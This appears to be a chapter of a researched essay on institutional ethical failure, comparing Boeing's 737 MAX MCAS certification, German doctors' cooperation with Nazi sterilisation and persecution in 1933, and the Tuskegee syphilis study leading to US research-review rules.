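The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pitched up steeply. In one test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, the control column became lighter as the pilot pulled it back, whereas FAA rules require a smooth feel. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they didn't solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

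MCAS began as a narrow fix for a situation that airline pilots would rarely face. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and he judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond in four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing replied that the rules didn't oblige it to share those documents.

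The minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting include a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and an authorised representative agreed. The description was technically defensible because the software is part of that system, but it also made MCAS look like the kind of familiar, low-risk item that the FAA was willing to delegate.

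On 30 March 2016, Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail's stabiliser further at low speed, to meet the FAA's rules on how an aircraft behaves near a stall. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the maximum movement in one activation rose from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The newspaper also reported that the redesign removed the requirement for a second instrument to detect strong g-forces before MCAS acted. MCAS, which was meant for rare high-speed turns, could now act in the minutes after take-off, when both aircraft later crashed.

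Each MAX carried two sensors measuring the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it couldn't detect when they disagreed. In December 2015, an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After the redesign expanded what MCAS could do to the aircraft, Boeing neither re-evaluated the system nor analysed what would happen if one or more of its parts failed.

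Further warnings came that June, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft (adjust the tail so that the aircraft flies level without constant force on the controls). An authorised representative raised the danger of false sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot who fought MCAS could over time leave the aircraft badly out of trim. MCAS later activated repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, pushing the nose down more than twenty times.

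Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to react. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, although none of them reported to him. As at NASA, the person who signed didn't have the relevant facts that others in the organisation knew.

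Pilots knew even less about MCAS. Within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The Lion Air aircraft had a near miss on 28 October 2018. A newly fitted sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down, but a third pilot travelling in the cockpit's spare seat told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain logged the warnings he had seen but not the switches the crew had used to stop MCAS. The next day's crew therefore had no record of how to stop it, and their manual did not mention MCAS.

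### The undue-pressure survey

In November 2016, at the height of certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated staff about undue pressure. Of the more than 520 people who responded, about 39% had perceived such pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine percent of respondents were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, staff mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of having two roles.

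About 200 of the 520 people who answered the survey (39%) said they had felt pressure. If the unit already had about 1,500 members, only a third of them answered, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so. But even if nobody else had felt any pressure, those 200 would be roughly one in seven of the people who checked Boeing's work for the government. The survey covered several airliners, not just the MAX, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* (2019), so it cannot show how much pressure the engineers who dealt with MCAS faced.

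Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, cited a different figure from the survey, telling Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. According to a Wall Street Journal story reposted on a pilots' forum as *From WSJ*, more than 80% were confident that procedures existed to deal with it. These answers don't contradict the 29%, since people can know how to file a complaint and still be afraid to file it.

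According to the same story, Boeing apparently prepared the results for all the project administrators and authorised representatives on its airliner programmes. Congress got the results from a whistleblower rather than through Boeing's formal handover of documents. Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, testified that the company regularly trained managers in how to treat delegated staff, and that the FAA had audited its response and agreed with it. The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017, four months after the survey.

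The complaints continued after the crashes. Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* quotes an employee who felt that "my bringing up issues is not appreciated". Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the FAA had again raised concerns about the delegated staff's independence, which Boeing said it took "with the utmost seriousness". A later survey that Boeing commissioned suggests that matters may have improved. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that 24.1% of respondents expressed some concern, and that the number of concerns appeared to be falling. The 24.1% may not be comparable with the 29% and 39% from the earlier survey, because the two surveys may have asked different questions.

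### Drift or deception

Barkett and colleagues interpret the MAX as a case of gradual drift, in which each change to MCAS was assessed as acceptable and nobody had to weigh lives against profits. The FAA's own draft review, written after the first crash, partly supports this account because it found that Boeing had complied with the certification rules. The House committee also concedes that not every authorised representative who kept information from the FAA broke a rule.

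The case fits normalisation of deviance less well than *Challenger* does. NASA had years of flights on which damaged O-rings held. MCAS had no record in airline service when Boeing's engineers accepted its single sensor, so they relied instead on the 737's long history and on an assumption about pilots' reactions that Boeing's own test had contradicted. Turner's incubation period describes the case better, since the warnings accumulated and people misread them or set them aside.

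Prosecutors focused on deception, and in January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. The agreement was worth more than $2.5 billion and deferred prosecution for three years. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS's expanded role. The Justice Department said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. It also said that other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the expansion.

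One of the two pilots was Mark Forkner, who had asked to have MCAS removed from the manual. In November 2016, after encountering the more powerful version in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later, he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from another training document. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, but a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

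Boeing denied hiding MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, it said that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had called it new. The committee partly agrees, saying that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, or even from some airlines, but worked to play it down.

The evidence of knowing concealment is stronger for a different feature, an alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing found that the alert didn't work on most MAXs. An authorised representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and a year later it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. The FAA didn't consider the alert necessary for safety, but it was part of the approved design, so Boeing had to supply it in working order.

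Drift and deception both played a part. Drift or plain error more likely explains the single sensor and the missing failure analysis, since nobody at Boeing stood to gain from a crash. Deception may explain why the FAA's training group never learned what MCAS had become. But the 2013 meeting makes it hard to believe that only a few people were responsible. A group there agreed to avoid calling MCAS new, more than three years before Forkner's message. Once Boeing had promised airlines that pilots wouldn't need simulator training, anyone who described MCAS fully put that promise at risk. People at several levels therefore had the same reason to say less, even without conspiring.

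### The door plug and after

Other warnings concerned the factory. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 assembly plant in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the programme that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. When they met, Pierson pointed out that the military would stop production over problems like these. By Pierson's account, the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing didn't slow the production line. The committee found no evidence that these problems contributed to either crash.

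On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and had closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing had no record of the work. In June 2025, the NTSB blamed the company for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

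By then, an expert panel had reported on Boeing's safety culture. Congress had required the FAA to convene the panel in an aircraft certification reform law that, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, took effect on 27 December 2020. In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, the panel published 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. It also found that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit in a way that made retaliation harder but still possible, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off. More than seven years after the survey, delegated staff still had some reason to fear the consequences of speaking up. The panel did not investigate the door plug.

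The criminal case ended without a conviction. In May 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal that December. The department then reached a new agreement not to prosecute, worth about $1.1 billion, over the objections of many victims' relatives. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he doubted that this served the public interest.

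The FAA has been easing its restrictions on Boeing in stages. After the door plug failed, it capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. In 2019 it had taken over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue these certificates again in alternate weeks. It also renewed the company's delegated authority for three years from June 2025.

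## German medicine before and during 1933

In Nazi Germany, unlike at NASA or Boeing, doctors killed patients deliberately. They also sterilised many more people by force, and the government wanted them to do both. *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) estimates that between 310,000 and 350,000 people were sterilised and at least 230,000 people with disabilities were murdered in the so-called euthanasia programmes. This is an extreme case of political capture. Yet when Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, Germany had some of the strictest rules of the day on medical experiments, and its largest medical associations had an elected president. Historians still disagree about how much of their ethics doctors had given up before the new government could force them to.

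### The rules of 1900 and 1931

Prussia, the largest German state, issued a directive on medical experiments in December 1900. It followed a scandal over Albert Neisser, a dermatologist who had injected women with serum from syphilis patients without their consent. The directive covered any procedure that wasn't meant to diagnose, treat or immunise. Clinics could not carry out such procedures on children or on adults who weren't fully competent, and could carry them out on other adults only if they consented after being told about the possible harm.

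In February 1931, the interior ministry of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democratic government from 1918 to 1933, issued national guidelines on new treatments and experiments. Doctors had to explain a new treatment and get the patient's clear consent, except in an emergency, and could not exploit a patient's poverty to obtain it. The guidelines banned all experiments on people who hadn't consented. They came sixteen years before the Nuremberg Code, the principles that judges set out at the post-war trial of Nazi doctors.

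*Not a Slippery Slope or Sudden Subversion* (Hanauske-Abel, 1996) calls the Weimar rules "extraordinarily advanced" and says that the Nazi government stopped enforcing them. That was a failure by the state, and it doesn't show how many doctors would have followed the rules without enforcement. The rules protected individuals from researchers, but they didn't address whether a surgeon could sterilise somebody for the supposed good of the population. Many doctors had already begun to change their minds on that question.

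### Racial hygiene and doctors' incomes

Eugenics, which its German supporters often called racial hygiene, was an international movement that tried to improve the biological quality of a population by influencing who had children. Eugenics was respectable almost everywhere. Indiana passed a sterilisation law in 1907, the US Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1927, and American states eventually sterilised at least 64,000 people. In August 1932, an international eugenics congress in New York elected the German psychiatrist Ernst Rüdin president. A German doctor who favoured sterilisation in 1932 was therefore not defying the standards of his colleagues abroad.

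Some of the argument was about money. According to *Human dignity in the Nazi era*, the number of people in Prussian asylums rose by 429% between 1885 and 1900, while the population grew by 48%. In 1911, a prominent science journal offered a cash prize for the best essay on what "bad racial elements" cost the state and society. In 1920, the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a tract on "life unworthy of life", arguing that the law should permit killing some incurable patients, including people with severe mental disabilities.

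*Six Values Never to Silence* describes early talk of killing the incurable to save money, which the medical profession had not yet embraced. The article also reports a less dramatic change that was under way at least two years before Hitler took power, as the idea spread that doctors owed their duty to the *Volk* (the German people as a whole) rather than to the individual patient. The 1931 guidelines, which protected the individual, therefore appeared at about the same time as this rival view was gaining support.

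Doctors were also getting poorer. Doctors returning from the First World War had increased competition for patients, and Hanauske-Abel reports that the profession's average taxable income fell by 34% during the depression. The Hartmannbund, an association of doctors in private practice, fought the government and the health insurance funds over working conditions. Czech and colleagues write that this dispute became a struggle against Weimar democracy itself.

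Many doctors blamed Jewish colleagues. A census in June 1933 counted 5,557 Jews among 51,527 doctors, or more than 10%, while Jews made up about 1% of the population. In Berlin, around 39% of doctors were Jewish. *The Nazification of German physicians, 1918-1937* (1998) lists what doctors hoped to gain from the Nazis, including higher incomes, weaker insurance funds and the jobs of the Jewish doctors whom the regime would remove.

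### How many doctors were Nazis

Nazi doctors founded their own organisation, the National Socialist Physicians' League, in 1929. It promoted racial hygiene and offered the party experts on public health. Eagan (2019), in *Normalizing Evil*, gives its membership as 2,786 in January 1933, 11,000 later that year and more than 42,000 in 1942. The January figure amounts to about 5% of the doctors in the country. (Eagan also says that about 2,500 joined in the first year, which would mean that the league then barely grew until Hitler took power.)

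Figures for doctors' membership of the Nazi Party itself conflict, mostly because writers confuse early members with everyone who ever joined. *Why did so many German doctors join the Nazi Party early?* (2012) claims that more than half of German doctors joined during the Weimar Republic. Weisz and Hemstreet (2024), in *The Medical Professional Elimination Program*, say that 6% were involved before the party took power and that about 45% eventually joined. But they also write that 38,000 doctors had joined by January 1933, which would have been about 74% of the profession. Eagan gives nearly the same number for all the doctors who ever joined.

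The 6% figure is much more plausible for before 1933 because it roughly matches the league's membership, though the league did not at first require members to join the party. The 45% figure goes back to the historian Michael Kater's *Doctors under Hitler* (1989). Czech and colleagues put the total higher, at 50–65% by 1945. On either figure, doctors joined at an unusually high rate. DrBicuspid's *Maxillofacial surgery's dark past in Nazi Germany* compares their 45% with about 25% for teachers.

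Most doctors who joined the Nazi Party did so after joining had become useful or prudent, so party membership cannot explain why associations representing the whole profession acted so early.

### The medical journals of 1933

Hanauske-Abel, a paediatrician at Cornell University's medical school, wanted to know what those associations had said and done at the time. Their own files were of limited use, since the German chambers of physicians acknowledged in 1986 that they had destroyed potentially embarrassing documents about their dealings with the regime. The journals survived in libraries around the world, so he searched the 1933 volumes by hand, leaving out the Nazi medical journals to avoid distorting the selection. More than half of the documents he quotes come from the *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, the most widely read journal on professional politics.

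The table lists the actions of doctors' organisations alongside those of the people who could coerce them. It combines his dates with dates from Czech and colleagues.

| Date | Doctors' organisations | Government, party and public employers |
|---|---|---|
| November 1932 | The two largest associations ask the Weimar government for a sterilisation law | |
| 30 January 1933 | | Hitler becomes chancellor |
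| Early March | | Hospitals in Berlin and Breslau dismiss Jewish doctors |
| 21 March | The associations' president offers Hitler their services by telegram | |
| 23–24 March | The associations decide to act against their Jewish members and accept a Nazi commissioner | Parliament gives Hitler dictatorial powers |
| 30 March | The president announces that he will hand his post to the commissioner | |
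| 1–7 April | | The party boycotts Jewish businesses and surgeries, and a new law removes Jews from the civil service |
| 22 April | | The labour minister bars most Jewish doctors from treating insured patients |
| 14 July | | The government issues the sterilisation law |

Members had elected Alfons Stauder president of both the Hartmannbund and the Deutscher Ärztevereinsbund. Stauder said he was leaving "by voluntary agreement", and the meeting approved unanimously. His successor, Gerhard Wagner, was a Nazi. On 8 April, the Prussian Chamber of Physicians declared that none of its members was likely to "shed a single tear" for the democratic government.

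The associations sometimes acted against Jewish doctors before the law required it. Stauder urged insurers to replace Jewish doctors as soon as possible. On 8 April, Karl Haedenkamp, the executive director of the Hartmannbund, published a list of measures already in force and remarked that the associations were still bound by the existing law "just for the time being". Two weeks later, the labour minister issued a decree that Haedenkamp had helped to write. Hanauske-Abel calls it the first state decree against Jewish doctors and places it four weeks after the associations acted. This slightly overstates how far the associations were ahead of the state, because the civil service law of 7 April already covered Jewish doctors in universities and public health, and some hospitals had begun dismissing Jewish staff before the associations acted.

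Haedenkamp openly described the rules as an "employment enhancing strategy" for the profession. Within a year, the number of Jewish doctors certified to treat insured patients fell from 5,308 to 3,641. Doctors' average income rose by 11.3% over about the same period. Part of this rise was probably due to economic recovery, but Hanauske-Abel notes that doctors' incomes grew significantly faster than those of lawyers or the general population.

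The petition of November 1932 is the most important document because nobody can attribute it to fear of Hitler. In it, the associations asked for a law that would "permit and regulate" sterilisation. The law of July 1933 went further, requiring the operation "even against the will" of the patient and allowing the use of force. Doctors had to report patients with supposed hereditary illnesses, a category that included alcoholism. A special court of one lawyer and two doctors decided each case in secret. The petition doesn't prove that the associations wanted compulsion, but the *Deutsches Ärzteblatt* printed the compulsory law in full and called it "an act of altruism".

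Doctors then applied the law so zealously that in 1937 Wagner complained to Hitler that they were sterilising whole families who lacked the schooling to pass the intelligence tests. Within a year, the regime had restrained them.

### What the journals leave out

Official statements are weak evidence of what most doctors thought. Hanauske-Abel chose excerpts he considered representative, and he concedes that personal bias could affect both the choice and the translation. Editors and association leaders wrote nearly all of the excerpts. By the time Stauder sent his telegram, the government was already jailing its opponents, and a doctor who objected had little chance of being published. A vote recorded in the minutes as unanimous may have included people who kept quiet.

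Eagan, drawing on a book published in 1950, describes how members of the physicians' league and uniformed stormtroopers dragged Jewish doctors from their beds on 1 April 1933, beat them and made them run at gunpoint. Some of the victims were about 80 years old. Jewish doctors had the most to fear, but other doctors who opposed the Nazis could expect harassment too.

The records of the German Society for Internal Medicine (DGIM) show a more cautious motive than the telegrams do. According to the society's published account of a committee meeting, its chairman, Alfred Schittenhelm, explained that he had tried to keep Jewish speakers out of the 1933 congress because he wanted it to match the national mood, but also because he feared that they would attract disturbances and damage the congress's reputation abroad. The committee of about 25 approved. The congress's message to Hitler on 18 April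 expressed "genuine admiration" and did not mention the worry over disturbances.

Even insincere statements could do harm. A doctor with private doubts who kept reading about unanimous votes had reason to think he was alone. If people follow a norm because they think their colleagues do, as Bicchieri argues, this could have made him less likely to act on his doubts.

### Slope, subversion or convergence

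Leo Alexander, who advised the American prosecutors at the doctors' trial, argued in 1949 that the crimes had "started from small beginnings". Doctors first accepted that some lives were not worth living, and then gradually widened the category from the severely ill to the socially unproductive, the politically unwanted and finally all non-Germans. This is the slippery slope account, in which each step makes the next one easier to take. (Psychologists have since tested in the laboratory whether wrongdoing spreads more easily when it grows by degrees.)

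Hanauske-Abel thinks the dates refute the idea that German medicine declined in small steps, because between March and July 1933 the medical associations gave up their independence, turned on their Jewish members and welcomed forced sterilisation. But his documents mostly date from late 1932 to late 1933, so they cannot rule out a decline that took thirty years. Silver (2003), in *The Decline of German Medicine, 1933–45*, traces the decline to the growth of nationalism and racism from the end of the nineteenth century. Reis, Wald and Weindling (2019), in *The Holocaust, medicine and becoming a physician*, call the sequence of Nazi medical programmes "gradual", though they are not replying to Hanauske-Abel.

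The killing of patients supports Alexander's account better than the events of 1933 do. The *Deutsches Ärzteblatt* printed the phrase "extermination of life not worth living" in August 1933, but the official killing programmes began only in 1939. According to Weisz and Hemstreet, doctors at a children's hospital in Leipzig that year refused at first to kill a severely disabled baby without Hitler's permission. They wanted authorisation rather than objecting on principle, but their refusal still suggests that the norm against killing patients lasted several years longer than the norm against forced sterilisation.

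German doctors long preferred an account that Hanauske-Abel calls sudden subversion, in which a few Nazis seized the profession before anyone could stop them. Karsten Vilmar, then president of the German Chamber of Physicians, said in 1987 that by the time doctors could see clearly, "it was too late to do anything". He said there were at most 400 culprits, but didn't explain how he had reached that number. Alexander had also described a "rapid decline" in medical ethics under Nazi propaganda, in the same article as his slippery slope argument.

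The strongest evidence against this version is that the associations asked for a sterilisation law two months before Hitler took office, when Nazi doctors were a small minority of the profession. Coercion explains some of what followed, and the government did remove doctors' freedom to organise against it. But coercion doesn't explain why the doctors' leaders helped draft the government's decrees. Czech and colleagues also reject the idea that a few radical doctors were to blame, and say that non-Jewish doctors offered no significant opposition to the persecution of their Jewish colleagues.

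Hanauske-Abel argues that the profession changed abruptly and mostly of its own accord because three previously separate forces converged in 1933. Association leaders wanted influence with the government, scientists wanted to put racial hygiene into practice, and doctors wanted the incomes and posts of their Jewish colleagues. Each group could get what it wanted by supporting the regime.

This explanation fits the dates best, but it is easier to apply afterwards than to test, because Hanauske-Abel gives no way of telling in advance when such interests have converged. Racial hygiene and falling incomes both existed well before 1933, so the change of government has to explain most of the timing. American states also had respected eugenicists, a depression and sterilisation laws, but they sterilised about 64,000 people over roughly seventy years, compared with more than 310,000 in Nazi Germany.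 The main difference was probably a dictatorship that removed the legal and political limits on what doctors could do. Hanauske-Abel's strongest evidence is that many doctors were ready to use that freedom.

German doctors announced the new standard on the title page of their leading journal, which in July 1933 carried a decree from Wagner forbidding doctors "of German origin" to refer patients to Jewish doctors or consult with them. The decree ended, "Objections are excluded." None of this resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, because the doctors did not gradually come to expel their colleagues after a series of smaller expulsions had turned out harmless.

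### A new medical ethics

The regime later taught medical students its own ethics. Florian Bruns and Tessa Chelouche found in 2017 that every medical school in the Reich had to offer an ethics course from 1939. The government appointed a lecturer at each of the 28 schools, all long-standing party members. Nazi Germany seems to have been the first country to make medical students study ethics.

The textbook, by a general practitioner and party official named Rudolf Ramm, kept much of the traditional language about conscience, sacrifice and Hippocrates. But Ramm put the hereditary health of the *Volk* ahead of the individual patient, and excluded from the *Volk* anyone the regime considered racially or genetically inferior. A doctor could therefore follow this code faithfully and take part in murder. Czech and colleagues conclude that medical ethics became another tool for designing and justifying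 the regime's programmes.

The course came too late to cause the changes of 1933, but it could stop younger doctors from seeing that anything had changed, since they had never practised under the old norm. After that, enforcing the rules of 1931 again would not have been enough to restore the standard, because many doctors no longer accepted the belief behind those rules, that each patient's interests count.

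Some doctors refused to carry out the sterilisation law or cooperate with the killing of patients, according to Czech and colleagues. Few did so, but the regime rarely punished those who declined to take part. Ramm himself told students that doctors should decide for themselves whom to treat and when.

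## Medical research in the United States before the 1974 law

In August 1947, American judges in Nuremberg convicted German doctors of crimes that included experiments on concentration camp prisoners, and set out ten principles for research on human beings. By then, the United States Public Health Service had spent fifteen years watching syphilis run its course in several hundred black men in Alabama, who thought its doctors were treating them. It continued the study for another twenty-five years, and American medical journals kept publishing the results.

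### The Nuremberg Code and its readers

The judges' principles are now called the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must be legally able to consent, be free from force, fraud or deceit, and know enough about the experiment's purpose, length and methods to make an informed decision. Other principles limit the risk to what the humanitarian importance of the problem justifies, and rule out experiments whose results researchers could get in another way.

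Much of the text of the Nuremberg Code came from Andrew Ivy, a medical researcher whom the American Medical Association (AMA) had appointed to advise the prosecutors. ACHRE, a presidential committee that in the 1990s investigated Cold War radiation experiments, describes how the judges used his work in *The American Expert, the American Medical Association, and the Nuremburg Medical Trial*. Ivy wrote that custom and medical ethics had already established his rules, and the judges repeated this. The AMA adopted a shorter version, which also required voluntary consent, on 11 December 1946, two days after the trial opened. When a defence lawyer asked whether such rules had existed in print in America before that month, Ivy said no, and that they were "understood only as a matter of common practice".

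About 70% of American doctors belonged to the AMA and received its journal. But the journal printed the new rules in small type among the minutes of a long meeting, where ACHRE thinks only an exceptionally diligent reader would have found them.

ACHRE also interviewed researchers who had worked in the 1940s and 1950s, and its findings suggest that Ivy was right about only some of them. Those who experimented on healthy volunteers could point to a tradition of consent going back at least to Walter Reed's experiments around 1900, but those who studied sick patients worked in a tradition where patients trusted the doctor to decide for them. The Code had no legal force, and its origin in the camps made it easy for ordinary researchers to think it was about somebody else. Jay Katz, a psychiatrist and law professor at Yale, summed up the profession's attitude as "It was a good ethics code for barbarians,"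 according to MIT Technology Review.

### Tuskegee, 1932 to 1972

The Tuskegee study in Alabama began with a plan to treat people. Around 1930, the Public Health Service surveyed syphilis in six southern counties and found the highest rate, 35%, in Macon County. It concluded that mass treatment was feasible, but after the 1929 crash there was no money for it. In 1932, Taliaferro Clark, who ran the service's venereal disease division, decided that the county offered a "ready-made situation" for observing the untreated disease instead, and planned a six-month study.

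The service enrolled 399 men with latent syphilis, the stage after the early symptoms subside, and later 201 men without the disease for comparison. The official inquiry, conducted by the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel, found no evidence that anyone ever wrote a protocol (*Report on Charge I*, 1973). In 1932, doctors could already treat latent syphilis with arsenic and heavy metals. The treatment took up to two years and could be toxic, but in one set of results from that year, 85% of treated patients had satisfactory outcomes, compared with 35% of untreated patients.

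The panel found no evidence of informed consent, but it described the men as having submitted voluntarily to examination. Brandt (1978), in *Racism and Research*, used letters in the National Archives to show that this description was too generous. Raymond Vonderlehr, the doctor who recruited the men, found that they cooperated only if he offered treatment, so he promised it. He gave most of them a mercury ointment that didn't work. When he needed to perform spinal taps for a diagnostic test, the service invited the men to a "special free treatment".

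In the summer of 1933, the service had to decide whether to stop the study. Vonderlehr suggested following the men for another five to ten years. The doctors now wanted autopsies, and a colleague, O. C. Wenger, replied that "we have no further interest in these patients until they die". From 1935, the Milbank Memorial Fund, a private foundation, contributed about $50 per man towards burial, which mattered a great deal to poor families.

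The researchers called the Tuskegee syphilis study a study of nature, but they intervened to keep the men untreated. In 1934, Vonderlehr asked local black doctors not to treat them. In the early 1940s, the Army told some of the men to begin treatment at once. The Public Health Service gave the draft board a list of 256 men to exempt from treatment, and the board agreed.

Penicillin became generally available in about 1953. Some doctors still doubted its value in late syphilis or feared a severe reaction to it, and defenders of the study have cited these doubts ever since. The panel nevertheless concluded that the service should have offered it to the men by then. Jay Katz, a panel member, argued in *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I* that the medical dispute was beside the point, because nobody had told the men that a treatment existed. Doctors' disagreement about penicillin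 was a reason to explain the choice to the men, and it can't justify deceiving them. Almost 30% of the men had obtained some penicillin elsewhere by 1952, though only 7.5% had received an adequate dose. Vonderlehr wrote that he hoped antibiotics had not "interfered too much with this project".

Anyone who read the journals could see the harm. The first report, presented at the AMA's annual meeting in 1936, found that 16% of the infected men showed no sign of illness, compared with 61% of the uninfected men. Another report ten years later showed that the proportion who had died was nearly twice as high among the infected men. Further papers appeared every few years, and Brandt found no significant protest from the medical profession.

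Peter Buxtun, an employee of the Public Health Service, made the objection that eventually mattered. According to PBS's *Tuskegee syphilis study whistleblower dies at age 86*, he wrote in 1966 to officials at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the part of the service then running the study. The next year they summoned him to Atlanta and reprimanded him for impertinence. They repeatedly rejected his call to treat the men, and he left for law school.

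On 6 February 1969, the CDC convened a committee to decide whether the Tuskegee syphilis study should continue. The committee met for three hours and ten minutes. One of its five members worked for the Milbank Memorial Fund, and Sidney Olansky, who had co-written papers on the study, attended as an adviser. The meeting summary lists seven deaths mainly due to syphilis, whereas Brandt, relying on a 1955 paper, says there were at least 28. The committee worried that treatment could kill men whose hearts or nerves the disease had already damaged. This was a real medical concern, but it called for examining each man and explaining the risk to him. Instead, the committee advised treating only men with signs of active disease and continuing the study.

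According to Katz, one member repeatedly argued that there was a moral duty to treat the men. The others seemed reassured by the thought that good relations with the local medical society would leave "no need to answer criticism". The summary also records that they agreed nobody would ever repeat this type of study.

In 1970, James Lucas, a senior official in the venereal disease branch, wrote that nothing learned from the study would prevent, find or cure a single case of infectious syphilis, but Brandt reports that Lucas still recommended continuing it. Two of his colleagues proposed ways to end the study, but it went on until Buxtun gave documents to Edith Lederer, a reporter at the Associated Press. The first national press reports appeared in July 1972, and the government stopped the study that year. Of the infected men, 74 were still alive. Brandt estimates that syphilis had directly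 killed at least 28 men and perhaps more than 100.

### Beecher's 22 examples

Tuskegee was a government project in a poor rural county, but it probably wasn't exceptional. Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, had shown this in "Ethics and Clinical Research", published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 1966, six years before the Tuskegee study became public in 1972. According to Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017), the paper gave 22 examples in which he judged that researchers at prominent institutions had "risked the health or the life of their subjects" without informed consent.

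Beecher had earlier tried a quieter approach, but his long 1959 article on the subject in the AMA's journal attracted little attention. In the spring of 1965, he presented eighteen examples to a group of journalists in Michigan, and newspapers picked up the story. Harkness, Lederer and Wikler, in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, recount that colleagues accused him of breaching professional etiquette by going public and of presenting rare lapses as common. He added 32 examples and submitted the paper to the AMA's journal, which rejected it. The *New England Journal* published it after several rounds of revision, with 22 examples left.

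Beecher took the examples from published work, much of it in leading journals. In one, researchers compared an antibacterial drug with no treatment to see what complications a streptococcal throat infection would cause. He wrote that only two of his original 50 examples mentioned consent. He left out the researchers' names and the references to their papers, explaining privately that he wanted to prevent criminal proceedings against them, but this made it harder for readers to check his judgments. Because he picked the cases, they can't show how common such research was. A later interview study by the sociologist Bernard Barber gives some support to his broader claim, since it concluded that a "significant minority" of biomedical researchers might not live up to high ethical standards.

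*Ethics and Editors*, by Brackbill and Hellegers, cites a survey reported in 1966 in which most medical journal editors did not consider it their job to check whether researchers had protected their subjects' rights.

Beecher nevertheless distrusted formal rules. He thought that researchers should seek consent but could rarely obtain fully informed consent, and he did not favour review committees. He considered an intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate and responsible investigator a more reliable safeguard. His own career is a reason to doubt this. He admitted in 1965 that people could have criticised past work in his laboratory, and BioEdge quotes the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno on projects that Beecher directed for the Army in the early 1950s, which exposed healthy people to hallucinogens without their consent. Tuskegee is a stronger reason, because a doctor can be conscientious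 only towards the people he thinks he owes something to. J. R. Heller, who had recruited the uninfected men, told reporters in 1972 that the study was "perfectly straightforward" and "perfectly ethical".

### From committee review to the 1974 Act

The government had already begun to rely less on the individual researcher. In February 1966, four months before Beecher's paper appeared, the Surgeon General, William Stewart, announced that the Public Health Service would fund outside research on people only if a committee of colleagues from the researcher's institution had reviewed it. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, the method of obtaining consent, and the balance of risks and benefits. Beecher's paper probably helped strengthen later rules.

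The Public Health Service's 1966 requirement for committee review did not apply to its own research, including the Tuskegee study. The service extended committee review to its own programmes in 1967, but did not require committees to keep reviewing projects they had approved. It relied on researchers to report significant changes or new problems.

By the early 1970s, more than 700 research institutions had review committees. In *Report on Charge III*, the part of the Tuskegee inquiry that dealt with federal policy, Katz, Brown and colleagues called these committees an important advance but found serious defects. The standards were vague, committees did not publish their decisions, and nobody had devised an effective way to enforce the rules. Researchers often obtained consent "in form alone and not in substance". The report also objected that the government had left regulation largely to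 the biomedical professions. It proposed a permanent national board that would include members from outside those professions and be independent of the health department, which both conducted and funded research.

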